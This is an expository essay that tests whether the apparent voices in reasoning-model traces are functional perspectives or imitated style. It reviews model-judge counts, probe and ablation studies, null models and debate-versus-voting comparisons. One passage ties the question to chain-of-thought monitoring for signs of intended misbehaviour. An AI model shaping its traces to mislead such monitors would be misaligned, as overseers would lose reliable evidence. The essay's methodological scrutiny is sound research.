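# Apparent Voices in AI Reasoning Traces: Testing for Functional Perspectives Against Stylistic Imitation

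## Voices in reasoning traces and three explanations of them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives an answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to thousands of words. It often reads like a conversation, with a proposed step, an objection that starts with "wait" or "but", and later a resolution. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) named this pattern "society of thought".

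An apparent voice is a set of segments (sentences, or short runs of sentences) that a reader attributes to one speaker. The term implies nothing about what happens inside the model. A functional perspective is an apparent voice that also has its own persisting state inside the model and performs a function the other voices do not. Whether any apparent voice is also a functional perspective is an open empirical question, and it matters to anyone who treats traces as evidence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers watch traces for signs of intended misbehaviour. An objection from "the critic" in a trace is less reassuring if the model contains no persisting critic whose later behaviour the objection could predict.

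### Making a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of mostly human text. A good deal of that text is dialogue. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by format and found 8.3 percent in comment sections and discussion forums, 2.5 percent in audio transcripts and 0.8 percent in question-and-answer forums. The total, 11.6 percent, is only a rough measure of dialogue, since some transcripts are lectures and the dialogue in novels is counted elsewhere. The total also depends on how a developer filters the data, rising to about 20 percent with a quality filter that favours text resembling GPT-4 conversations and falling to about 7 percent with one that favours educational pages.

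Some developers train models on reasoning traces before reasoning training proper begins. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for a family of open models. The middle stage of training uses 100 billion tokens, of which roughly 8.3 billion are synthetic "thinking" text, including traces from the QwQ and Gemini models. A model trained this way has already been trained on many machine-written "waits" before anyone rewards it for a correct answer.

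Reinforcement learning comes next. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to this stage. The reward depended on a correct final answer and a simple output format, and it placed no constraint on the reasoning itself. For each question the model wrote a group of answers, and answer i received the training signal

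A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one answer in four is right, and the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the right answer gets a signal of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes all of the successful text more probable, including any "wait" as well as the arithmetic. Over many questions, a useless habit should gain little from this unless it tends to accompany good checking, in which case it could become more common along with the checking. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and at one point its use of "wait" increased suddenly.

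People did more to shape the style of the better-known DeepSeek-R1. Before its reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tuned it on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the model, annotators rewrote traces in a natural, conversational style, a language model imitated the rewrites to produce more examples, and people checked the results. The developers wanted first-person reasoning because users found it more engaging.

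Many smaller reasoning models are made by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a family of models distilled from R1, which includes versions with 1.5, 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The versions built on Qwen2.5 models were trained on about 800,000 samples that the developers had curated with R1. Researchers who study the internals of reasoning models often choose one of these for its smaller size. A distilled model learned both R1's style and its methods by imitation, so the fact that the style was imitated doesn't by itself show that it plays no part in the model's reasoning.

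All of these models write one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next. Korbak and colleagues explain that while a network processes a token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. A result in a late layer can reach an early layer only through the written trace, which the network reads again as it goes on. The trace therefore serves as working memory, and a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through it. So any sentence in a trace can affect what follows, whoever seems to be speaking, just as a carried digit in long addition affects the sum without coming from a speaker.

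### Looking inside the network

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the main channel for them, the residual stream: a long list of numbers for each token, to which every layer adds its own output. Leaving out some rescaling, the update from layer l to the next is

x_(l+1) = x_l + attention(x_l) + feedforward(x_l + attention(x_l)).

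The attention part consists of many units called heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The feedforward part works on each token separately.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. It can be as simple as a linear or logistic regression (*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, 2026). In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model had just reached a correct solution to a number puzzle. After the first few layers, the probes were usually more than 90 percent accurate. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

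A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. An SAE approximates the activation list x as a sum of feature directions, x ≈ a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + …, and its training penalises both reconstruction error and feature activity. The SAE that Kim and colleagues used has 32,768 features. A person, or sometimes a language model, names each feature based on the passages where it is active, so a label such as "surprise" is an interpretation.

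Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations x while the model writes, so that x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. When Lee and colleagues added the directions their probes had found, the model would report that an unsolved puzzle was solved, or the reverse. Steering can show that a direction influences behaviour, which a probe alone can't. But one direction may alter several behaviours together, which makes it hard to know which of them changed the answer.

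### One trace and three accounts of it

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Here is an invented trace for that puzzle:

> 30 + 4 = 34. 34 − 3 = 31, not 32. 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. Wait, 8 × 4 = 32, and all four numbers are used.

The roles overlap if we divide this between a proposer, who offers 34 and later 8, and a critic, who answers each time. The critic's last line contains the multiplication that solves the puzzle, so deleting it removes part of the solution along with the criticism. The critic also objects to 31 because it misses the target, but overlooks that the attempt leaves out the 25. If there was a lasting concern with using all four numbers, it did not appear there.

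On the style-only account, the voices are an imitated style and contribute nothing to the answer. The model has seen people talk this way, and perhaps seen annotators' rewrites, and it applies the same style to arithmetic it would have done anyway. The DeepSeek-R1 report gives this view some support when it cautions that the model's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". But the account can't fully explain R1-Zero, which had no such engineered examples and still came to write "wait" more often. Kim and colleagues argue that the conversational structure does not appear to be merely stylistic.

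On the useful-format account, the dialogue in a reasoning trace helps the model reason, even if no separate perspectives produce it. In human text, a correction or a second look often follows the word "wait". A model that has learned this pattern is more likely to check its work after writing the word, much as the heading "Proof" makes a proof more likely to follow.

On the separate-perspectives account, at least some voices are functional perspectives. The critic would have standards or commitments of its own, and some state belonging to it would last through the proposer's lines and shape the critic's next turn.

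A LessWrong commentary on the society-of-thought paper lists three similar possibilities, all of which its author considers consistent with the evidence. Models may repeat patterns of speech because those patterns help with reasoning, which is close to the useful-format account. They may build internal representations of reasoning entities with different roles, which is close to separate perspectives. Or they may form internal hypotheses and strategies, and combining these may produce text that happens to resemble a conversation. Like the style-only account, this last possibility treats the conversation as a by-product, but it allows for real variety in the underlying hypotheses and strategies.

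The explanations predict different results when an experimenter edits the critic's lines in an unfinished trace and has the model continue from there many times.

| Account | Delete the critic's lines | Reword them as monologue | Move them elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style-only | Accuracy falls only by what the lost arithmetic was worth | No change | No change, provided the arithmetic still makes sense in its new order |
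| Useful-format | The model checks less and accuracy falls, unless another cue prompts a check | Checks already on the page keep their value, but fewer new ones follow | New checks appear where the cue now stands |
| Separate-perspectives | Checking suffers and the critic's later lines lose their thread, while proposals continue much as before | No change, and the critic's standards carry over into later lines | The moved lines still shape the critic's later turns more than the proposer's |

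No single column can distinguish the three explanations. Rewording should not change accuracy if the voices are only style, or if they are robust perspectives that don't depend on their wording. Deletion should lower accuracy under both the useful-format and the separate-perspectives accounts. It could also lower accuracy under the style-only account if the deleted lines contained arithmetic, so an edit to the critic should be compared with an edit to equally informative text elsewhere in the trace.

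### Five criteria for a functional perspective

Necessity is the most familiar requirement. Let A(T) be the share of correct answers when the model continues from trace T. Here, a voice is necessary if removing it lowers A(T) by more than removing other segments of the same length and similar content does. The comparison is imperfect because two sentences rarely carry exactly the same information.

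If the voices have separate functions, damaging one should have selective effects. Damaging the critic's text should reduce checking and leave proposing mostly intact, and damaging the proposer's text should do the reverse. A general fall in accuracy after either edit would be consistent with a model that performs poorly whenever its text has a gap.

Persistence requires something that lasts from one of a voice's turns to the next. The critic's activations at its second turn should share a state with those at its first, and the proposer's activations in between should not share it in the same way. The test has to rule out simpler explanations, such as both of the critic's turns containing the word "not". It also has to account for the network's ability to read the earlier turn while generating the later one, which might make the two consistent without a critic that persists between them.

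Invariance to wording means that paraphrasing a voice without changing its content should not change its contribution. If "Wait, 8 × 4 = 32" and "Multiplying by 4 gives 32" lead to different continuations, part of the voice's effect comes from its wording.

The remaining criterion is a gain over both chance and independent attempts. To rule out patterns that any division of a trace would show, an experimenter can assign segments to imaginary speakers at random and check whether the real division does better. The comparison with independent attempts is needed because a trace with two proposals contains two tries at the puzzle. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and two tries, that is 51 percent, even with no exchange between them. Countdown suits this comparison because anyone can check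 which try hit the target. Where answers are harder to check, a vote can stand in. Guo and colleagues raised R1-Zero's competition score from 77.9 to 86.7 percent by sampling several answers to each question and taking the most common one. Those separate runs don't interact, so an apparent debate inside one trace has to produce a larger gain than repeated sampling does with the same compute before the gain can be credited to the debate.

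### Why a useful format passes for separate speakers

Much of the confusion comes from treating the style-only account as the only alternative to real voices. If accuracy falls when conversational text is removed, or rises when it is added, that counts against the style-only account. But both results are also expected under the useful-format account, so neither shows that the voices are real.

The labels add to this problem. Readers attribute a line to the critic largely because it checks something, so if an experimenter deletes all the critic's lines, a decline in checking follows from the labeling. Selectivity is informative only if the experimenter identifies the voice by other means, or damages some of its turns and measures the effect on the others.

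The experiments by Lee and colleagues show that a model can check its answers without apparent voices. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown with R1-Zero's method, and it learned to write a flat list of attempts, each followed by a verdict in brackets such as "(not 28)" or "(this works)". Nothing in such a trace sounds like a second speaker. Among the model's 576 attention heads, they found 33 that attend to the target number in the prompt, and narrowed these down to three. They then took 300 puzzles that the model had solved correctly and switched off the three heads at every verdict. The model almost always failed to accept a correct solution and kept producing attempts.

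So the heads are necessary for checking, and switching them off does fairly selective damage, since proposing continues. Both findings concern a mechanism that compares a result with a target, and that mechanism might serve one apparent voice, several or none. It also seems to predate the reasoning training. When the team showed the original pretrained model five worked examples and switched off the 33 heads, checking mostly failed in that model too.

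The results from a larger model in the same study are harder to interpret. When the team switched off a set of 351 heads in a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, the model usually began by rejecting a correct solution. It then corrected itself, in one case with "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Many readers would take this for a second speaker stepping in. Lee and colleagues suspect that parts of a larger checking circuit were still working. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it did not test for a state that lasts from one "wait" to the next.

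## Counting voices with model judges

A willing reader can find a second speaker behind a single "wait", so researchers need a procedure that treats every trace alike to measure how common apparent voices are. Kim and colleagues used a model judge, which is a language model that labels or scores another model's text. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read traces that six models had written for the same 8,262 problems. The problems came from public test collections and ranged from true-or-false logic expressions to murder mysteries and graduate-level chemistry.

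Two of the six models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, are reasoning models. The other four are instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. The most useful comparisons are between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 and between QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, because each pair was trained from the same pretrained network. The models were prompted to reason step by step in a marked block before answering, so the instruction-tuned models produced traces too.

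### Four behaviours and twelve roles

The judge counted four conversational behaviours in each trace. Question-answering is a question followed later by its answer. A perspective shift is a move to a different idea, viewpoint, assumption or approach. A conflict of perspectives is a disagreement or tension with another perspective, or a correction of it. Reconciliation brings conflicting views together.

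The judge also applied a scheme that the sociologist Robert Bales published in 1950 for coding the talk of small groups. Six of its twelve roles involve asking for or giving information, opinions or suggestions. Another three are negative (disagreement, tension and antagonism), and the last three are positive (agreement, solidarity and the release of tension).

To compare the models, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression for each behaviour:

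Y_ij = α + Σ_m β_m Model_m,ij + γ log(Length_ij) + μ_i + ε_ij.

Here Y_ij is 1 if trace j on problem i shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. The term μ_i accounts for everything specific to problem i, including its difficulty and topic, so the comparison is between models working on the same problem. The length term adjusts for longer traces having more room for any behaviour. The coefficient β_m is the remaining difference in probability between model m and its instruction-tuned counterpart.

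| Measure | R1 compared with V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | +0.345 | +0.459 |
| Perspective shift | +0.213 | +0.378 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +0.012 (not significant) | +0.293 |
| Reconciliation | +0.191 | +0.344 |
| Asking roles | +0.189 | +0.200 |
| Giving roles | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| Negative roles | +0.162 | +0.450 |
| Positive roles | +0.278 | +0.312 |

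On the same problem, after adjusting for length, R1's trace is 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain more than one question-and-answer pair. Most of the differences are large, and with 49,572 traces, they are unlikely to be noise.

The exception is conflict, the behaviour closest to a debate. For R1 the difference from V3 is about one percentage point, with a 95 percent interval from −0.3 to +2.7. Kim and colleagues report this figure in the supplement but omit it from the main text's list of results for R1. R1's traces contain more conflicts than V3's (3.19 per trace against 1.50), but information-giving increases proportionally more (29.7 against 8.3). QwQ-32B shows a clear increase in conflict, so the finding holds for one of the two model pairs.

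The labels for the Bales roles can also mislead. The two most plainly interpersonal roles, antagonism and solidarity, average 0.00 per trace in both reasoning models. Most of the "negative emotional" total (about three quarters in QwQ-32B's traces) comes from tension, which the codebook defines partly as expressing uncertainty. A line such as "I'm not sure this factorises" would count as tension even though it doesn't involve a second speaker.

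Kim and colleagues also measured reciprocity by dividing the number of traces with both sides of a role pair by the number with either side. For asking for and giving information, this ratio adds little to the count of traces that ask. Nearly every trace gives information, so the traces that do both are the ones that ask.

The length adjustment answers the most obvious objection to these results, but its equation uses a single γ for all six models. If few of V3's traces are as long as R1's, the adjustment depends more on the assumed logarithmic curve than on comparisons between traces of equal length.

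### Harder problems, more conversation

Kim and colleagues found that most of the behaviours appear more often in R1's traces when the problem is harder, which should not happen if the voices were decoration applied at a constant rate. They measured difficulty in two ways, by asking the judge for a rating from 1 to 7 and by counting how many of the four instruction-tuned models got the problem wrong. The pattern holds for both measures, which agree moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Traces on the main set of GPQA, a graduate-level science test, averaged 6.9 perspective shifts and 6.0 conflicts, while those on simple true-or-false expressions averaged 1.5 and 0.5.

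The pattern has exceptions. One set of logical deduction puzzles has the lowest difficulty rating, 1.08, yet its traces averaged 3.1 conflicts. A set on logical fallacies, rated 4.15, averaged only 2.1. The comparison is also between the average difficulty of problems whose traces show a behaviour and those whose traces don't, without controlling for trace length. Harder problems tend to need longer traces, so length may explain part of the trend.

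Even with those reservations, the result counts against the crudest form of the style-only account, but it fits the useful-format and separate-perspectives accounts equally well. A model that makes more failed attempts on a hard problem has more failures to remark on, and the judge was counting such remarks.

### Giving the voices personalities

The judge next divided each trace among speakers. It first counted the perspectives in the trace. It then filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire on behalf of each one and wrote a short description of that perspective's expertise. Finally, it went through the trace again and assigned each stretch of text to a perspective.

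The questionnaire gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Personality diversity on trait j is the standard deviation of those scores across the N perspectives in a trace,

P_j = √[(1/N) Σ_i (v_ij − v̄_j)²],

where v_ij is the score of perspective i and v̄_j is the average. A trace with a single perspective gets a diversity of zero.

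For example, in R1's trace on an organic chemistry problem, the judge found five perspectives, including a planner, an expert at recalling similar reactions and a "critical verifier". Their agreeableness scores were 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3, for a diversity of about 1.10. Without the verifier, whose function is to check the others, the diversity would be 0.50, so more than half of it comes from that one perspective.

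That score of 1, the lowest possible, follows almost automatically from the questionnaire. Its two agreeableness items cover being generally trusting and tending to find fault with others, and text that checks earlier steps for errors will score low on both. The neuroticism items cover handling stress and getting nervous, so hesitant text will score high. As a result, a checking passage and an uncertain passage look like two people with different temperaments.

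Agreeableness and neuroticism are also the traits on which the reasoning models stand out most. With the number of perspectives held constant, R1's traces are more diverse than V3's by 0.297 on agreeableness and 0.567 on neuroticism, compared with 0.103 on extraversion and 0.110 on openness. QwQ-32B shows the same ordering with larger differences. On conscientiousness, both reasoning models are less diverse than their counterparts, by 0.291 and 0.402. Kim and colleagues connect this pattern to research on human teams, in which variety in extraversion and neuroticism tends to help performance and variety in conscientiousness tends to hurt it. But conscientiousness may vary less in the traces for a reason unrelated to teamwork, since all parts of a long, careful trace look careful.

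For expertise, they converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far the embeddings in a trace lie from their common centre. The reasoning models again scored higher, by 0.179 for R1 and 0.250 for QwQ-32B.

As a check that relied less on the judge, Kim and colleagues fed traces from R1 and three instruction-tuned models into Llama-3.1-8B and recorded which features of a sparse autoencoder became active. R1's traces activated a wider range of features that a language model had classed as related to personality or expertise. This supports the claim that R1's text is more varied, but it can't show that R1 has separate internal states, because the activations were measured in Llama as it processed R1's finished text.

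### Testing the judge on human debates

The judge's answer can't be checked on traces because they have no known number of speakers. Kim and colleagues therefore tested the judge on 1,196 conversations from Intelligence Squared, a series of public debates with two to eight participants. They removed the speaker labels, joined each debate into one block of text, and had the judge recover the speakers.

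The judge did this fairly well. The rank correlation between its count of speakers and the true count was 0.86, and for turns it was 0.89. To score how well the judge assigned words to speakers, the researchers matched its speakers to the real ones in whichever way gave the most agreement. The judge placed 82 percent of the text correctly with two speakers, 76 percent with three and 69 percent with four. These figures are well above chance, but with two speakers and two labels, the better of the two possible matchings gets at least half of the text right whatever the judge does.

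The expertise measure did less well. Diversity in the judge's descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with diversity in the debaters' actual biographies. The personality scores were not compared with the debaters' own personalities in this way.

A separate test compared the judge's counts of behaviours with those of one human rater, who coded 30 traces on general problems and 50 from a small model in training. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.86 for conflict, 0.74 for perspective shifts, 0.66 for reconciliation and 0.63 for question-answering. A second model, GPT-5.2, agreed with the judge more closely, at 0.80 or above on all four. Two language models may share tendencies in interpreting text that a person lacks, so the human figures deserve more weight, although they come from only one rater.

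Neither kind of test would detect a judge that consistently overcounts. A rank correlation depends only on order, so a judge that reported four, six and eight speakers for debates with two, three and four would score a perfect 1. The agreement statistic, an intraclass correlation called ICC(3,1), is unaffected by a constant difference between raters, so adding two conflicts to each of the judge's counts would not change the score.

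### The missing test on single authors

Every Intelligence Squared debate has at least two participants, so the validation shows that the judge can count speakers when there are several, but not how often it finds several when there is only one. Kim and colleagues don't report that false-positive rate, and their voice counts are hard to interpret without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge reports two or more voices in 95 percent of texts by several speakers. If it also reports them in 5 percent of texts by one author, that report is 19 times as likely for a text by several speakers as for a text by one. If the rate for single-author texts is 80 percent, the report is only about 1.2 times as likely, so it provides almost no evidence of more than one speaker.

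Two kinds of human writing would suit the test. Worked solutions from textbooks are tidy, so a good judge should usually find one voice in them. Think-aloud protocols would be harder to judge. In these, psychologists ask people to say whatever goes through their minds as they solve a problem, and the transcripts contain false starts, questions and corrections, all from one person. A fair comparison would match them to the model traces in length and number of corrections. If the judge found three voices in a typical student's protocol, finding three in R1's trace would show only that R1 writes like a student thinking aloud.

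There is some evidence that the judge can report a single voice, since it did so for V3's traces on the chemistry problem and a sentence-rewriting task. But those traces go straight to an answer with little or no self-correction, so they don't test the important case, a trace with frequent self-correction.

The judge's instructions are likely to produce a high false-positive rate in text that contains self-correction. Kim and colleagues list signs of a new perspective, including the words "but", "wait", "actually" and "let me check", and moves between setting up a problem, calculating, verifying, correcting errors and summarising. They ask the judge to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary between perspectives. A student working alone who sets up an equation, solves it, says "let me check" and fixes a sign would produce several boundaries. When R1 rewrote the single sentence "I flung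 my hatred into the burning fire", the judge divided its trace among seven perspectives.

The use of "we" raises the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues find two personas in a trace from a 3-billion-parameter model partway through training on Countdown, and they infer from the pronoun that the personas recognise themselves as a group. But the trace opens with "we need to find a combination of these numbers", and mathematics textbooks with a single author also use "we" this way.

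Kim and colleagues are more cautious about the larger question of whose conversation this is. They say their goal is "not to take sides" on whether a trace is discourse among simulated people or one computational mind's simulation of such discourse. They add that even this distinction becomes unclear if, as some theories hold, human thought is itself an internalised conversation. That reply is reasonable as interpretation, but it leaves the false-positive rate open, because how often a judge finds several voices in one person's writing is a question of measurement.

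### When a failed sum counts as a conflict

The same Countdown trace shows how the codebook works line by line. The target is 14 and the numbers are 3, 56, 66 and 44. The judge divided the text between a calculator, which tries sums, and an evaluator, which comments on the lack of progress. The calculator makes eight attempts, each ending in a statement such as "This equals 164, not 14".

The judge counted eight conflicts of perspectives in those eight attempts, along with eight instances of verification, a category that covers explicit checks of a result against the target. All eight conflicts fall within the calculator's turns, and none within the turns of the evaluator, which is supposed to be the second persona. If a conflict of perspectives requires two perspectives, all eight lack the second one.

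In the calculator's first turn, the four failed sums also counted as four questions with answers and four perspective shifts. Kim and colleagues include "Let's try X...? This gives us Y" among their examples of question-answering, so any trial followed by its result can qualify. Under this codebook, even the flat lists from Lee and colleagues' Countdown model could count as a lively exchange.

R1's chemistry trace has the same feature. The judge counted five conflicts in one turn that it assigned to a single perspective. Much of that turn consists of hedges in which one clause qualifies the one before it. V3's short paragraph on the sentence-rewriting task is the clearest case. The judge attributed the whole paragraph to one perspective but still counted a conflict, a reconciliation and two perspective shifts.

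The human rater agreed with the judge about conflict more than about any other conversational behaviour, so these examples don't mean that the counts are random. But the two could agree because both detect correction, which is also common when someone works alone.

A keyword detector doesn't need a model judge but has the same problem. In the single-author preprint *The Parliament Inside*, Videnov (2026) used one and found "debates" in 7 to 53 percent of decisions by models playing betting and strategy games. The detector uses phrases like "but wait" to mark the start of a debate and words like "safe" or "double" to identify a voice, so it can't distinguish a cautious speaker from a sentence about a safe bet.

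### Do the voices explain the accuracy gap?

Kim and colleagues go beyond counting and estimate how much of the reasoning models' advantage runs through these behaviours. Their method is mediation analysis, which splits the effect of one thing on another into routes. For a behaviour k, the indirect effect is

λ_k × δ_k,

where λ_k is the number of extra instances that a reasoning model writes and δ_k is the change in accuracy that goes with one extra instance. The model includes the four conversational behaviours, the four groups of Bales roles and four "cognitive" behaviours: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. It adjusts for trace length and compares traces on the same problem, using 7,738 problems with answers that could be marked reliably.

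The text of the supplement reports a total effect on accuracy of 0.26, or 26 percentage points. It lists 0.07 through social behaviours, 0.01 through social behaviours that encourage cognitive ones, and 0.06 as the direct effect, which add up to only 0.14. The supplement's table of estimates lists the direct effect as 0.253. With that figure, social behaviours account for about 24 percent of the sum of the parts, which matches the "more than 20%" in the caption to the main mediation figure. With 0.06, they would account for about 57 percent.

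The published summaries differ too. In the abstract on Google's publication page, Kim and colleagues attribute over 60 percent of the accuracy advantage to social behaviours. They give no percentage in the abstract of the version they posted on 15 January 2026, and they use the same wording for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The figure of about 24 percent has the best support because it follows from the detailed estimates.

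Those estimates also show which behaviours produce the effect. Multiplying λ_k by δ_k gives about +0.080 for the positive roles, which equals the whole social route, and +0.036 for question-answering. Nearly nine in ten of the positive instances in R1's traces are simple agreement. Perspective shifts (about −0.020) and conflict (−0.017), the two behaviours that most resemble a clash of viewpoints, are associated with slightly lower accuracy. The remaining routes are small.

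When several models attempt the same problem, those that struggle have more mistakes to correct, and some never find the answer. So the negative signs needn't mean that conflict does harm.

The definitions also overlap. The codebook's examples of conflict include "Wait, that can't be right", and backtracking occurs when a model realises that a path won't work and goes back to try another. One sentence can easily count as both, so part of the estimated path from conflict to backtracking may be true by definition. The overlap is far from complete, since across the full set of problems each extra conflict goes with only 0.16 extra instances of backtracking. The route from social to cognitive behaviours is also just 0.01, so removing it would barely change the total. But the overlap does affect how the analysis divides that total between social and cognitive behaviours. The purely cognitive route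 comes out at about zero, which is surprising for checking and backtracking. This could happen if much of the same activity had already been counted under the social categories.

The mediation analysis treats agreement as a cause of success, but success could also cause agreement. A model that has just found a correct solution may well add "yes, that works". Comparing traces on the same problem doesn't remove this possibility, because models that solve the problem have more to agree with than models that don't.

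## Null models for apparent voices

A null model describes the values a measure would take if a trace contained no functional perspectives. Even in such traces, agreement between apparent voices could correlate with accuracy. To interpret an observed correlation between the two, a researcher needs to know how strong it would be under the null model.

A null model should change one thing and keep the rest the same, including length, difficulty, topic and the number of discourse markers (words such as "wait", "hmm" or "oh" that manage the flow of talk). On the useful-format account, these words can prompt a check even if no separate speaker produces them. Kim and colleagues held the problem and the trace length fixed in their regressions, but not the number of markers. Some of the difference they found between models could therefore come from one model writing "wait" more often.

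A null model should remove the relationship that the claim depends on. To test whether the critic has its own function, the researcher reassigns the voice labels, which removes the link between voice and function. To test whether the voices help each other, the researcher has to disrupt the exchange between them while preserving what each voice contributes on its own.

### Shuffling the labels

Suppose a trace has 20 segments and a reader attributes 8 of them to a critic. Ten of the 20 segments catch an error, including 7 of the 8 attributed to the critic. A permutation test leaves the text and the ten catches unchanged and randomly reassigns the eight critic labels among the 20 segments. On average, four of the labels would fall on segments that catch an error.

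There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 segments from 20. In 120 × 10 = 1,200 of these, exactly seven labels land on catches, and in another 45 all eight do. The chance of seven or more is

(1,200 + 45) / 125,970 ≈ 0.01.

The judge may have labelled these segments "critic" because they catch errors. If so, the result is not evidence that the model that wrote them has a critic that specialises in catching errors. A monologue with ten corrections would pass the same test. For example, it would be unsurprising if the "critical verifier" in R1's chemistry trace verified more than the other perspectives, since its label already implies that.

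The labels therefore have to come from cues independent of the outcome. A judge could label each segment using only its vocabulary and phrasing, with the results and verdicts blanked out. A program could separately determine which segments catch an error, which is easy in Countdown because it only has to redo the arithmetic.

Even blind labels can mislead if they follow the discourse markers. Suppose 9 of the 20 segments open with "wait" or "but". Of those nine, seven are the critic's, eight catch an error, and six are both. Of the other 11, two catch an error, and one of those two is the critic's only other segment. The totals are the same as before, but the researcher now shuffles labels separately among segments with and without a marker. The chance that seven or more of the critic's segments catch an error rises from 0.01 to 0.36. In this trace, the opening words account for nearly all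 of the critic's apparent tendency to catch errors.

A full shuffle also scatters labels that came in runs. Both a critic's lines and a model's errors tend to cluster, and two clustered things can overlap by chance more often than they would after a full shuffle. One remedy is to slide the sequence of labels along the trace, wrapping round at the end, which preserves the runs. A trace of 20 segments has only 20 such positions, including the original, so no single trace can give a probability below 0.05, and the test needs many traces.

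### Attempts that never interact

Where answers are hard to check, the baseline for an exchange between voices is a vote among separate attempts. If one attempt is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three independent attempts is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

A trace with three voices would have to score above 64.8 percent using the same total number of tokens. In Countdown, where one success in three attempts is enough, it would have to exceed 93.6 percent.

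Real attempts by one model are not independent, because a question that misleads it once will often mislead it again. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use a standard formula for this. If the errors of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then n attempts are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, three attempts are worth about 1.9, and no number of attempts is worth more than 1/ρ, or about 3.3. To see the effect on accuracy, suppose that three times in ten all three attempts share a single outcome, and are otherwise independent. The vote is then right 63.4 percent of the time. It is safer to run the vote and measure it than to calculate it from the success rate of one attempt.

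Voting can also lower accuracy. If the model is right 40 percent of the time and its wrong attempts all give the same answer, a majority vote of three attempts is right only 35.2 percent of the time. On such questions, a trace could beat the vote and still do no better than a single attempt, so it should have to beat both.

### Debates between separate models

Kim and colleagues cite research in which conversations among several agents improved accuracy, and they expect something similar inside one trace. In a typical debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. An improvement could therefore come from the exchange, the vote or both.

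Several studies have compared debate among agents with answers produced without debate. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debates among five agents with a vote on five initial answers, across seven tests. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, used 23 small open models and compared three agents debating for three rounds with nine separate answers. *MADIAVE* (2025) describes a comparison using ten model calls for each method, on inferring attribute values that the input only implies.

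| Study and model | Single attempt | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% (best variant) |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% (best variant) |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| *MADIAVE*, GPT-4o | 85.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |

Debate beats a single attempt in every row, but voting alone achieves most of that gain. Voting's lead in the first row comes entirely from a simple arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99 percent and debate 76. Averaged over the other six tests, the two are level. With Llama, voting stays ahead even without the arithmetic test. Voting also used less computation, because Choi and colleagues gave the debaters extra rounds. The exception, *MADIAVE*, gives both methods the same number of calls, but debaters still use more tokens because they have more to read.

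Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. An agent's belief can be represented as an urn of ten balls, six of them for the right answer. The agent reads the answers of five peers, each right with probability 0.6, and adds a matching ball for each answer. On average, three of the new balls are for the right answer, which makes nine out of 15, still 60 percent. The share of balls for the right answer is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.

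The agent in this model, however, only counts answers and never weighs arguments, so the model leaves out the effect a good objection is supposed to have. Real debates are less neutral. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, agents switched from wrong to right in 7.6 percent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 percent. The exchange corrected errors, almost all in the first round of reading, but a vote among nine separate answers did about as well.

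Their study also shows that a length limit can distort the comparison. Some debate transcripts exceeded the context window, and agents with no room left returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Debate initially trailed voting by 1.84 points, but after the team re-ran the affected cases with more room, the gap was 0.06 points. Comparing long conversational traces with short plain ones under a common limit carries the same risk.

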